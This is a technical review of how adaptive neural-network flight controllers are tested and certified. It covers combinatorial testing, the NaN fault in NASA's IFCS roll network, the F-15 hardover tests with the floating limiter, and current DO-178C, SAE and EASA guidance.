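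*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) combines several methods to test the conventional controller of a solar-powered German Aerospace Center aircraft with a wingspan of about 27 metres. The engineers first test the software on a grid of flight conditions, commands, gusts and faults, and can repeat these tests automatically after each major change. An optimisation program then searches for the aerodynamic errors and gusts that make the aircraft behave worst. Finally, Monte Carlo runs keep those aerodynamic errors fixed and vary the flight conditions and gusts.

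The last step can reveal a worse case that the search missed, but its failure rate applies only to an aircraft with those unfavourable aerodynamics. If 2 per cent of the runs failed and there were a 1 per cent chance of aerodynamics that bad, failures with those aerodynamics would contribute 0.02 percentage points to the overall probability of failure. Failures with better aerodynamics would add to it.

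*Robust H∞ control and worst-case search in constrained parametric space* (2025) deals with parameters that cannot vary independently. According to the paper, a Monte Carlo test can discard impossible combinations. This works well with a few parameters but can waste many draws when there are more. If the possible combinations form a circle that just fits inside a square, 79 per cent of draws from the square are usable. For the equivalent shape in ten dimensions, the figure is about 0.25 per cent, so each usable combination takes about 400 draws. The paper aims to design a controller by alternately tuning it and searching for its worst case, and to check how reliably such searches find the true worst case. Its controller, like Weiser's, is conventional.

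These searches could also test a fixed-weight network, since they need only a simulation and a score. For example, an engineer could look for the smallest change in the aircraft's dynamics that makes the network break a requirement. For an online-learning network, the search must also include the manoeuvres that set the weights. A search that varied only speed, altitude and stabilator position could have matched the values at which pilot B met the roll oscillation and still missed the problem, because the weights could have been different.

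## Covering combinations of parameters

Random runs may miss a particular combination of values. N-way coverage guarantees that every combination of values of any *n* parameters appears in at least one test, with far fewer tests than it would take to cover every combination of all the parameters. In 2010, NASA researchers used three-way coverage on an early simulation of the IFCS controller and traced a serious numerical fault to one of its neural networks. They varied only the controller's gains, so the study provides no evidence of how the controller copes with damage.

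### Every pair in four tests

Barrett's *A Combinatorial Test Suite Generator for Gray-Box Testing* gives an example with three switches, each off (0) or on (1). Trying every combination takes eight tests, but four are enough for two-way coverage.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each appear once. No test has all three switches on, so the four tests would miss a fault that needs all three.

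Barrett's program, Testgen, builds such a table one column at a time. It starts with every pair of values for A and B, then fills in C so that each row covers as many new pairs as possible. If it had filled in C as 0, 1, 0, 1, B and C would have been equal in every row, and the table would have needed two more rows to cover the missing pairs.

With $k$ parameters of $v$ values each, the number of n-way combinations is

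$$v^n \binom{k}{n}$$

One test covers $\binom{k}{n}$ of them, because it gives every parameter a value. Dividing one by the other shows that full coverage takes at least $v^n$ tests. For 11 parameters with five values each, as in the 2010 study:

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1-way | 55 | 5 |
| 2-way | 1,375 | 25 |
| 3-way | 20,625 | 125 |
| 4-way | 206,250 | 625 |
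| All 11 together | 48,828,125 | 48,828,125 |

Real test sets are usually larger than the minimum because some combinations have to appear more than once. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the size of a set that covers all $n$-way combinations of $k$ parameters with $v$ values each grows in proportion to $v^n \log k$. Doubling the number of values therefore makes a three-way set about eight times as large, while adding parameters increases its size only slightly. Twenty on–off settings have more than a million combinations, but in *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues covered all the pairs with 11 tests and all the triples with 26.

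Random tests cover most combinations too, but the last few take a long time to turn up. For 20 parameters with ten values each, Testgen covers every pair in 212 tests, and Barrett estimates that random testing needs about seven times as many. (The chance that 212 random tests miss one particular pair is $0.99^{212}$, or 12 per cent. Barrett prints 22.)

### Bins for continuous values

A gain or an airspeed can take any value in a range, so the tester divides the range into bins. The generator chooses a bin for each test, and the computer then draws a random value from that bin. If a gain runs from 0.1 to 0.6 in five equal bins, a test assigned the top bin might set the gain to 0.53 or 0.58.

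The guarantee applies to the bins, not the values inside them. Suppose a fault appears only when three gains each lie in one particular tenth of their bins. A test with the right three bins has a one in a thousand chance of triggering it.

The placement of bin edges also affects what the tests cover. The fixed-weight network's limit on angle of attack changes at Mach 0.85, so a bin from Mach 0.8 to 0.9 contains both sides of that change, and a single draw from it tests only one. NIST recommends measuring branch coverage as a check. If the tests cover all the combinations and still miss branches, the tester has probably placed the bin edges badly.

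Testgen also lets a tester rule out impossible combinations, require higher coverage for a few chosen parameters, or make one parameter depend on another. Dependent parameters would suit injected failures, since the angle of a locked stabilator, for example, applies only in tests where the stabilator locks.

### Eleven gains and 487 runs

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a Simulink model that researchers had used in 2001 to understand the networks. The team planted no faults in the model and had no requirements document for the controller.

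One study varied eight gains in the conventional part of the controller and three learning gains in the networks, with five bins for each. Its three-way test set had 487 tests, almost four times the minimum of 125, so each three-way combination appeared about four times on average. The same number of random tests would have missed about 410 of the 20,625 combinations.

Each run lasted 10 seconds, in steps of 0.005 seconds. The simulated pilot moved the controls one way and then the other on all three axes at once. A run failed if it broke any of these limits:

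| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change in sideslip in one step | 5 degrees |
| Change in angle of attack in one step | 30 degrees |
| Change in height in one step | 1,000 feet |
| Roll rate | 200 degrees per second |
| Pitch rate | 110 degrees per second |
| Yaw rate | 30 degrees per second |
| Any output | Infinite, or not a number |

The first three limits are extremely loose. A change of 5 degrees in 0.005 seconds is a rate of 1,000 degrees per second, and a change of 1,000 feet in the same time is 200,000 feet per second. A simulated aircraft could slide steadily to 20 degrees of sideslip in one second without breaking any of the limits, although the F-15's software was meant to disengage at 5 degrees. The limits detect a simulation that has broken down, but a pilot could not necessarily have flown every run that passed.

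Slightly more than half of the runs failed. The failed runs had produced "not a number" (NaN), the marker a computer stores when a calculation has no defined answer, such as infinity divided by infinity.

### Treatment learning

To find out what the failed runs had in common, the team used TAR3, a program for treatment learning. This method looks for the smallest set of input ranges that most changes the mix of good and bad results. It scores each candidate rule by its lift:

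$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_c U_c f_c}{\sum_c U_c F_c}$$

Here $F_c$ is the share of all runs that fall into class $c$, $f_c$ is the share among runs that satisfy the rule, and $U_c$ is a score for the class. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues give an example from a re-entry simulation with 24 inputs, where they labelled the best quarter of the runs "best" and the others "rest". Among runs with two of the inputs in certain ranges, 82 per cent were best. Scores of 2 for best and 1 for rest reproduce the published lift of 1.46:

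$$\frac{2(0.82) + 1(0.18)}{2(0.25) + 1(0.75)} = \frac{1.82}{1.25} = 1.46$$

An engineer can reverse the scores to look for conditions that cause failures.

On the IFCS model, TAR3 could combine up to four inputs in a rule, but only one input stood out by itself. That input was a gain in the conventional roll controller, normally 0.5, which the tests varied from 0.1 to 0.6. Fewer than one run in ten succeeded when the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60. If failures score 1 and successes 0, the rule selecting this range has a lift of about 1.8.

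When the gain was outside the range 0.54 to 0.60, failures were still almost as common as successes, and no value of the gain was safe. If the bins were equal, about 58 of the 487 runs fell in that range, so it would account for only about a fifth of the failures. The rule was a clue to where the fault lay, but lowering the gain would not have removed the fault.

### From the roll gain to the exponential

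Thompson and colleagues next repeated the tests without the neural networks, and no run produced NaN. This result, together with the roll gain, suggested that the network correcting the roll command caused the NaNs.

They had also tried a model checker called MCP on the whole simulation. A model checker explores the states a program can reach and must store each one, which takes a lot of memory. MCP ran out of memory during the first pass through the control loop, while the networks were still learning. *MARGInS* (Davies, Pressburger and colleagues, 2014) reports that MCP completed seven passes without the networks.

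The team solved this by giving MCP a much smaller problem. They recorded all the roll network's inputs and outputs and found a time step at which every input was an ordinary number but the output was NaN. They then gave MCP those inputs and the C++ code for the roll network alone. MCP returned the sequence of calculations that led to the NaN, starting with an exponential whose input was unbounded.

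A squashing function of a kind common in neural networks shows how this can happen:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-x}}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

When $x$ is −800, the correct answer is −1 to any practical precision. But $e^{800}$ is larger than the largest number a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format, about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, so the computer replaces it with infinity, divides minus infinity by infinity and gets NaN. If the program first limited $x$ to the range from −50 to 50, it would return −1. When Thompson and colleagues placed a limit before the exponential in the roll network, the NaNs disappeared.

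NaN is especially harmful in a controller that learns. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a weight that becomes NaN stays that way until something resets it. An ordinary limit check may not catch it, because the comparison "NaN is greater than 20" is false and the value passes. Structural coverage would not have exposed the fault, since a single harmless run executes the same exponential.

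Thompson and colleagues did not try to determine whether the mistake was in the design or the implementation. They call the model research-level code and do not report the same fault in the software that flew on the F-15.

The fault that three-way coverage found was not rare. Half of all runs failed, so ten random runs would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of including a failure. Finding the cause was harder, and the 487 runs helped by giving TAR3 a well-spread set of results. The repeat without the networks then ruled out most of the controller as the cause.

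### What the 487 runs left out

The study's 487 tests covered every three-way combination of bins for the 11 gains. They could not have covered every four-way combination, because they contain at most 160,710 of the 206,250. More importantly, all the runs used the same pilot inputs, and Thompson and colleagues report no runs that varied control-surface failures, although the model could hold any surface at any position.

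The team could have included failures without adding many tests. Suppose it had added surface failure, manoeuvre and dynamic pressure as three more parameters, with five values each. By NIST's rule, the test set would have grown by a factor of $\log 14 / \log 11$, or about 1.1, to roughly 540 tests. At least one test would then have combined, for example, a stabilator locked at −4 degrees with a sharp roll and a high learning gain.

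*SYSAI for System Health Management*, a later NASA paper by He and Schumann on systems that diagnose faults, treats failures this way. If a hydraulic system has five valves, the failures form a five-dimensional space, where each dimension is how far one valve is stuck open. He and Schumann mention earlier researchers who used n-way combinations to choose tests from such a space.

The order of events may matter to an online-learning network, but it is harder to include. A test set that contains both a locked stabilator and an altered canard response covers that pair, whichever comes first. NIST's publication list, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance ACTS*, includes work from 2023 on ordered combinations for systems whose behaviour depends on their state. An F-15 tester could approximate ordered coverage by adding a parameter for the manoeuvre or failure that comes first.

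### The MARGInS tools

NASA's Ames Research Center combined these methods in MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems). The engineer supplies a simulation, the inputs to vary and the properties to check. The software generates tests, runs them and records which ones violate a property. It then clusters runs that behaved alike and uses treatment learning to find the input ranges that lead to the clusters with bad behavior. It can also propose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

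An early use of the combination was on the hover test vehicle, a prototype lunar lander that flew on compressed gas from scuba tanks. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues analysed simulations in which 656 runs met all the requirements, but 258 strayed more than three metres from the target and 167 came down too fast. Treatment learning linked the poor landings to a combination of the vehicle's mass, balance and initial tilt. The team restricted the tilt allowed on flight day and lowered the tank pressure for the first free hover, which succeeded. This is better evidence of the tools' practical value than the IFCS case, because the results changed how a real vehicle flew.

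Davies and colleagues and a later presentation, He, in *MARGInS*, describe further uses.

| System | What engineers investigated |
|---|---|
| Pad Abort 1, a test of the Orion spacecraft's escape system | The causes of unstable thrust, and the effect of errors in the wind model |
| Orion's first test flight | Which inputs had the most influence on each objective |
| IFCS | The NaN fault, and how long a failing run would last |
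| TSAFE, a tool for air traffic control | When two aircraft landing at the same airport come too close |
| ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system | How long before two aircraft nearly collide |
| A neural network that imitates a Boeing 747's motion | Where the network departs too far from a detailed simulator |

For Pad Abort 1, engineers analysed tens of thousands of runs with hundreds of variables. They found that the unstable thrust had causes in both the physics and the model.

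Davies and colleagues also compared n-way tests with tests designed to reach particular paths through a program that estimates drag. After 25 tests, the n-way set had covered 16 of 26 paths (62 per cent), and the other set had covered 21 of 33 (64 per cent). The second method reached more paths, but because the totals differ, these figures do not establish how much better it was.

Newer tools rely less on fixed test sets. He and Schumann note that an n-way generator produces all its tests before any are run, whereas their framework uses the results so far to choose each new test and concentrates on the boundaries between different kinds of behaviour. The two approaches could work well together for a flight controller, with an n-way set to spread the tests widely, followed by an adaptive search.

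### Whether a few parameters cause most faults

N-way testing saves a lot of effort by ignoring combinations of more than *n* parameters. NIST justifies this with what it calls the interaction rule: one or two parameters cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Its researchers have not seen a failure that required more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* attributes the overwhelming majority of failures to three or fewer parameters. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90 per cent of failures.

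The rule makes sense for programs that consist largely of decisions. NIST's example is a fault that appears when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. Programmers rarely write conditions with seven parts, so a mistake in a condition rarely takes seven particular values to trigger. The 2004 study that NIST lists as the empirical justification examined a large distributed database system.

A control loop can also fail when many small effects add up. Suppose six separate faults can each add 15 milliseconds of delay, and the aircraft becomes unstable when the extra delay reaches 70 milliseconds. Four faults add only 60 milliseconds, so it takes at least five to make the aircraft unstable. A three-way test set guarantees that any three of the faults appear together in some test, but it may not include a test with five or more.

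Large values of several gains together might have caused the NaN fault by pushing the exponential's input past its limit, or the roll gain alone might have been enough in some runs. TAR3 found one influential gain and no safe range for it, which suggests that other parameters mattered too, but Thompson and colleagues do not say how many were needed to trigger the fault.

### Combinations in learned systems

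*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) introduced DeepCT, which it describes as the first work to apply n-way testing to large neural networks. DeepCT covers combinations of neuron outputs rather than combinations of inputs. Guo and colleagues note that this can require a great deal of computation in large networks. Their survey also describes LV-CIT, which covers combinations of the labels a network can give to an image, and CIT4DNN, which covers combinations of features in a compressed description of the images.

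Two studies from 2026 tested the few-parameter assumption on learned systems more directly. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, altered images and text in several ways at once, for example by changing a picture's brightness, zoom and blur. With three kinds of alteration and six levels of each (including none), there are 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three. If the effects were independent, accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent under the separate alterations would give

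$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

under all three. The effects are often not independent, so the team trained a statistical model on the results with one or two alterations and used it to predict the rest. Its overall error for combinations of three and four was below 7 per cent. For average accuracy, then, pairs contain most of the information.

However, averages can hide failures on particular inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about pictures, making five kinds of change to the picture and five to the wording, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. On those questions, it failed only 0.5 per cent of the combined tests, but it failed at least one of them on 29 per cent of the questions. TestifAI's margin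 of error is far too wide to detect an average drop of half a percentage point.

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method exposed in two of the models.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Two-way coverage | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
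| Combinations that had often caused other models to fail | 80% | 80% |

Two-way coverage did better than random selection, and choosing tests based on what tends to cause trouble did better still. These models are much larger than the F-15's networks and do not learn while in use, so the percentages do not apply to a flight controller. The ranking is still a good reason to add the largest failures and sharpest manoeuvres to an n-way test set, along with any combination that an earlier version of the controller failed on.

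*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* uses n-way coverage for discrete parameters and an automated search for continuous ones. On the F-15, the n-way tests could cover combinations of surface, side and manoeuvre, and the search could then look for the worst angle and moment at which to lock the surface.

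## Deciding whether the tests are enough

The F-15 team could not test every set of weights its network might learn, so it relied on software outside the network to cut off dangerous commands before they harmed the aircraft. In simulation this worked well against a sudden, sustained fault, but the published tests do not include gradual or oscillating faults. The safety case also depends on the aircraft being undamaged while the failure is simulated, so it supports the safety of the experiment better than the value of adaptation after real damage.

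### The argument for flying

The team's main worry was a hardover, a rapid, sustained command that drives a control surface in one direction. Burken and Larson give the working assumption that signals from the network's single processor "may go hard over any time". Their argument for flying has four steps:

1. The aircraft flies only within a restricted range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres.
2. Within that range, the network may command anything at any moment.
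3. Monitors in the main flight computers keep the effects of the worst command within limits on acceleration and structural load.
4. The monitors disengage the network, and the conventional controller takes over.

If $u$ is any sequence of commands the network might send, the team had to show that

$$\max_t |\Delta a(t)| \le a_{max} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_t \ell(t) \le 0.8 \quad \text{for every } u$$

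where $\Delta a$ is the change in acceleration, $a_{max}$ the largest change allowed, and $\ell$ the load on any part of the structure as a fraction of its design limit. The weights do not appear in this statement. A bad command might come from bad weights, a programming mistake or a broken processor, and the monitors should deal with it in the same way. The question is therefore about three command signals instead of 23 changing weights.

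The monitors must then be proven, rather than the network. They ran in the four-channel flight computers, which held level A software, while the network's software was level B. Burken and Larson remark that a second, redundant network computer would have changed the task. Comparing the two computers' outputs could have exposed a broken processor, but not a design mistake common to both.

The team adopted this approach after its Lyapunov work proved inconclusive. Larson and colleagues nevertheless cite a proof of bounded errors and weights, like the one mentioned earlier. Both statements can be true if the proof covers an idealised controller and the project could not show that the proof's assumptions held for the real F-15, with its delays and altered dynamics. Jacklin points out that such proofs need a mathematical description of the aircraft at every flight condition of interest, which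 damage may invalidate, and that they do not guarantee how quickly the aircraft will recover. Burken and Larson write that the project's validation ultimately rested on limiting the size of the signals from the network's computer.

### The hardover tests

The pilots required that disengaging the network change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight. In level flight at 1 g, the vertical limit allows a peak of 3 g. The team also limited structural loads to 80 per cent of the design limit load, which is the largest load the structure is expected to meet in service.

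The first monitor tracked the aircraft's motion and disengaged the network when any quantity left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the nose was still rotating and the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. The printed limit is 5 g, which matches 6 g if it is measured from level flight. In a roll hardover, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The wider of the two permitted flight envelopes allowed 1 g sideways, twice what the pilots would accept.

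The floating limiter acts on the network's command without waiting for the aircraft to respond. It places a window around the command on each axis. The command can change at any rate inside the window, but the window follows it slowly. When a command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there and stops the network's learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network. With the limiter active, the peak acceleration was about 2.3 g, or 1.3 g above level flight.

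To check the structural loads, Larson and colleagues simulated three manoeuvres: 360-degree rolls at half stick, turns at 4g and rolling reversals at 3g. Each run contained one hardover, half a second later in the manoeuvre than in the previous run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They also print two examples from level flight, with the hardover at 15 seconds.

| Injected failure | Measure | Without floating limiter | With floating limiter |
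|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier −0.5 | Peak vertical acceleration | 11 g | About 2.5 g |
| | Peak sideways acceleration | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g |
| | Forward fuselage load, share of design limit | Over 200% | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator locked at trim | Peak vertical acceleration | 8.5 g | About 2.5 g |
| | Peak sideways acceleration | 1.75 g | Under 0.25 g |
| | Forward fuselage load, share of design limit | Over 150% | Well below 80% |

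The caption for the canard example includes a menu code that elsewhere stands for a multiplier of 0. If the code is right and the description is wrong, the test used a milder failure than the one described. Both examples used one of the F-15's alternative networks instead of the sigma-pi network, but this should matter little because a forced hardover replaces whatever the network would have commanded.

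Half a second contains 40 computing frames, so the tests tried one in 40 possible starting moments. An aircraft rolling at 100 degrees per second turns through 50 degrees in that time, and the worst starting moment could fall between two tests. Hardovers can also affect several axes at once. If each of the three axes can go hard over in either direction or stay normal, there are $3^3 - 1 = 26$ failure combinations, or 1,040 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre at the same half-second spacing. That is a modest number for unattended simulations, but Larson and colleagues do not report testing the combinations.

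The team did not fly any condition in which a hardover took the load above 80 per cent. The exception was when the preprogrammed stick movements seemed partly to blame and a repeat with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit. With the largest failures, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network within a few frames of engagement. Recorded inputs avoided this because the pilot's corrections reduced the demands on the network, but the result then depended on the pilot compensating well.

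### Requirements, passes and discrepancies

The hardover runs and the path tests described earlier were part of a formal test programme. Its plan listed the requirements as "shall" statements, and each requirement had a written procedure, usually with a script to supply the inputs and record the outputs. The person running each test and a witness both judged whether it passed. Project members did the work themselves, each in their own field.

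This method suits requirements with a definite answer. For example, a configuration file held the constants for the safety monitors. All four flight computer channels compared a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, and locked out the research mode if the checksum did not match. A tester can corrupt one value and see whether the lockout works. But the checksum will still match if an engineer enters the wrong limit and saves the file correctly, so the tests must also check the limit itself.

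When a test failed, the team wrote a discrepancy report and classified the problem as a required fix, a minor limitation, or something the crew could avoid by following a procedure. Testing then continued to the end. No failure was serious enough to require a new version of the flight program. The team corrected some problems with new configuration files, left other minor ones uncorrected, and repeated selected tests.

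Choosing that subset is difficult when one number affects many results. Suppose the limiter disengages the network too early in a hard turn, and an engineer fixes this by letting the window move faster. The turn now passes, but a faulty command can also grow faster, so the engineer also needs to repeat the hardover tests.

Burken and Larson report 14 disengagements caused by the floating limiter but do not describe any as a response to a genuine hardover. The disengagements are therefore better evidence that the limiter acted than that it caught dangerous faults. Even if all 14 ended harmlessly, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful disengagements would be 19 per cent under the statistical rule given earlier. The simulations are much stronger evidence than these few events.

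### Whether a hardover is the worst case

A broken processor might well send a hardover command. Bad learning is more likely to produce a command that grows or oscillates, as happened when the second-generation network's weights grew out of control. The floating limiter treats these two kinds of fault differently.

The permitted speed of the window is especially important for a growing command. With the stabilator locked four degrees from trim, the pitch window could move at 60 degrees per second cubed. A command that grows slightly more slowly never reaches the edge. If nothing opposes it, the pitch rate after $t$ seconds is almost

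$$\int_0^t 60s\,ds = 30t^2 \text{ degrees per second}$$

which comes to 30 degrees per second after one second and 60 after 1.4 seconds.

By comparison, a hardover that starts at the centre of the window begins 52 degrees per second squared from the edge. The limiter holds the command at the edge for 0.10 seconds, which adds about 5 degrees per second to the pitch rate before disengagement begins. The return to conventional control took one second, and would add another 26 degrees per second if the network's command faded evenly over that time. The growing command changes the pitch rate as much in about a second, and the floating limiter has still not acted by then.

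The first monitor would eventually catch the growing command, because its wider envelope limited the pitch rate to 60 degrees per second. But by then the nose would be rotating quickly, the same problem that made that monitor inadequate in the 10.5 g case. In practice the pilot and the rest of the controller would resist the error, and only a simulation could show by how much. The team could have tested such commands with the same simulator and scripts.

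An error that grows much more slowly is less dangerous, because the aircraft has little momentum when it reaches a limit and the pilot has time to react. Burken and Larson also describe a loads monitor that modelled the loads at 40 places on the structure and disengaged the network if any of them exceeded the design limit. This protected against slow errors regardless of the command.

Oscillating commands can stay inside the window indefinitely. Many aircraft responses behave roughly like a weight on a spring, with a damping ratio $\zeta$. If a steady command would eventually move such a system by one unit, a sudden hardover of the same size, held on, moves it at most

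$$1 + e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

units, while an oscillation at the worst frequency builds up to

$$\frac{1}{2\zeta\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

units. At the damping ratio of 0.43 measured in flight with a locked stabilator, these come to 1.22 and 1.29, so there is little difference. But at the largest canard multiplier, −1.75, the phase margin without the network was only 12.4 degrees. By a common rule of thumb, this corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.12, for which the results are 1.7 and 4.2. An oscillation could then cause more than twice the movement of a hardover of the same size, even if the hardover continued without interruption.

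The pilot can switch the network off, which is a reasonable defence against a slow oscillation but a poor one if the oscillation is fast or the pilot is helping to sustain it. Pilot B's roll oscillation continued long enough to receive a handling rating of 7 with the network still engaged. This showed that a network could behave badly without triggering the monitors, although the oscillation was not a structural emergency.

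### Tuning and testing on the same simulator

The engineers tuned the floating limiter on NASA's F-15 simulator until it met the acceleration and load limits, then validated the settings with the same simulator's loads model. A pass shows that the tuning worked in the simulator, but if the simulator underestimates a load, both the tuning and the test will share that error.

The aileron loads that reached 84 per cent of the design limit in flight, against a predicted maximum of 70, give an idea of how large such an error might be. If a hardover produced a predicted load of 80 per cent and the same proportional error applied, the real load would be

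$$80 \times \frac{84}{70} = 96\%$$

of the design limit. The structure would still be within its limit, so the team's margin was sensible, but very little of it would remain.

The clearance flights described earlier provided some independent evidence by testing the jolt of an ordinary disengagement on the real aircraft. They did not test it in the seconds after a hardover, when the aircraft is already moving abruptly.

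The team could have made the simulator tests more independent by tuning the limiter on some manoeuvres and testing it on others. They could also have repeated the hardovers with the aerodynamic data and signal delays changed by their estimated errors. Repeating the same simulation without such changes mainly confirms that it gives the same answer.

### A safe experiment and a useful controller

On the F-15, disengaging the network also removed the injected failure, so the fourth step of the argument is strong for a research flight. With a real jam, the network might disengage just when the pilot most needed it.

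The limit on the network's command is also a compromise. Suppose a damaged aircraft needs a correction of 80 units and the monitor allows 50. The limit prevents the network from harming the aircraft with a mistaken command of 80, but it also prevents the correction the aircraft needs. Developers of a production system would have to show that the limit is high enough for the network to help and low enough for the aircraft to survive a wrong command.

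The tests in this section mostly address the second half of that requirement. Evidence for the first half comes from comparing tracking, stability margins and pilot ratings with the network on and off. A useless network that always commanded zero would still pass every hardover test that did not replace its output.

Jacklin similarly distinguishes research from certification. A research project restricts the operating conditions, test hardware and adaptation tasks to demonstrate an idea in a reasonable time. This is legitimate for an experiment, but it leaves "future developers" to build a system that an airline could use.

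### The dispute over certification

When Jacklin wrote in 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any learning flight controller for civil use. The software standard at the time, DO-178B, required a verification plan, test cases and results, but Jacklin notes that it had no metric for judging whether the plan was adequate. The FAA and its designated engineers had to decide, and they had no earlier approval of a learning controller to use for comparison.

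Jacklin also says that a certification plan should explain why the developer chose each test point and how the points together give enough coverage. The half-second spacing of the F-15 hardovers, for example, needs such an explanation. A developer could justify it by repeating some manoeuvres at every frame and showing that the worst result hardly changed.

In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues argued that testing "can never reveal the absence of errors" and called for reviews and mathematical analysis as well. The objection also applies to conventional software, but a controller that learns raises further questions about whether its weights will converge, how quickly, and whether the aircraft will remain stable in the meantime.

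Santhanam offered a different view at a conference in the same year, and was the source of the point made earlier that learning software is deterministic given the same starting state and inputs. In symbols, each new set of weights is

$$W(k) = f\big(W(k-1),\, x(k)\big)$$

where $x(k)$ is the set of inputs at frame $k$ and $f$ is a fixed rule. Engineers can review $f$, test its code and replay a recorded flight to reproduce a fault. Jacklin reports that some developers therefore believed existing methods could satisfy every DO-178B guideline.

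Santhanam's point refutes the idea that learning software is inherently random, but the number of possible histories is still unmanageable. One 16-bit signal, sampled 80 times a second, has $65{,}536^{80}$ possible histories in one second, or about $10^{385}$. The starting conditions also vary in service, because software can reset the weights to zero but not the aircraft's speed, rotation and damage.

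A conventional controller also has memory, because the integral term in its error correction adds up past errors. But if the controller is linear, doubling every input doubles its output, so the result of one test predicts the results of many others. The F-15's learning rule is not linear, so a test at one size of error is a poor guide to another. If the weights start at zero and we ignore the dead zones, caps and error modification, doubling both the inputs and the learning signal makes the weights grow four times as fast. The network then multiplies those weights by the doubled inputs, so its command is eight times as large.

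Jacklin suggests testing the learning rule separately on an artificial aircraft model for which the correct weights are known. Engineers could then add sensor noise and check whether the weights still converge to the correct values. This would give a clear pass or fail for the rule itself, but passing would not prove that the rule works on a damaged aircraft.

Jacklin sees two ways to close the remaining gap for the whole controller: narrowing what it has to do and monitoring it in operation. The F-15 team did both. NASA also developed a Confidence Tool, which estimates the variance of a network's output while the network learns. A small variance suggests a reliable output, but Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot show whether the network has reached the best solution or a stable but inferior one.

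Such evidence could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems*, writes that DO-178B is "about correctness, not safety". In ordinary certification, engineers analyse a description of the system for hazards, then use the software standard to ensure that the program matches that description. A learning controller's program may match its description perfectly even though nobody knows enough about the behaviour the controller will acquire. Santhanam's argument about matching the program to its description is convincing, but Jacklin is right that certification also needs evidence about the behaviour.

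### What aviation guidance accepts in late 2026

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) later compared an example adaptive controller with every objective of DO-178C in an FAA-sponsored study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*. They explain that safety assurance depends on being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. They found it extremely difficult to say how the standard applied to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific one. Their report does not represent FAA policy.

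More recent guidance deals mainly with networks that stop learning before use. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, are preparing a joint document on machine learning in aviation. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, in which each training example includes the correct answer, and excludes functions more critical than level C. The draft would exclude the F-15's second-generation network both because it learned in flight and because its software was level B.

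The draft standard evaluates a learned component by its performance. Requirements for the whole system set the performance thresholds, acceptable errors and data quality, and the required evidence increases with the safety effect of a failure. After deployment, the component is treated as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. NASA tested its fixed-weight network in a similar way, using a specification that gave input ranges and permitted errors. The statement coverage required at level C reveals little about a network, so most of the useful evidence has to come from performance over the permitted conditions.

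The standard is not yet final. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance." According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), the approach starts by defining how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and those in which the learned component will operate. For NASA's fixed-weight network, the conditions for the learned component would include its speed and altitude limits. Developers can then compare their data and tests with the stated conditions. The paper says EASA gives them no further guidance on how to define those conditions.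 The paper proposes its own method for doing so.

EASA has published both technical guidance and proposed regulations:

| EASA document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published guidance |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation | Proposal, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
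| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning | Regulatory proposal, published in November 2025 |

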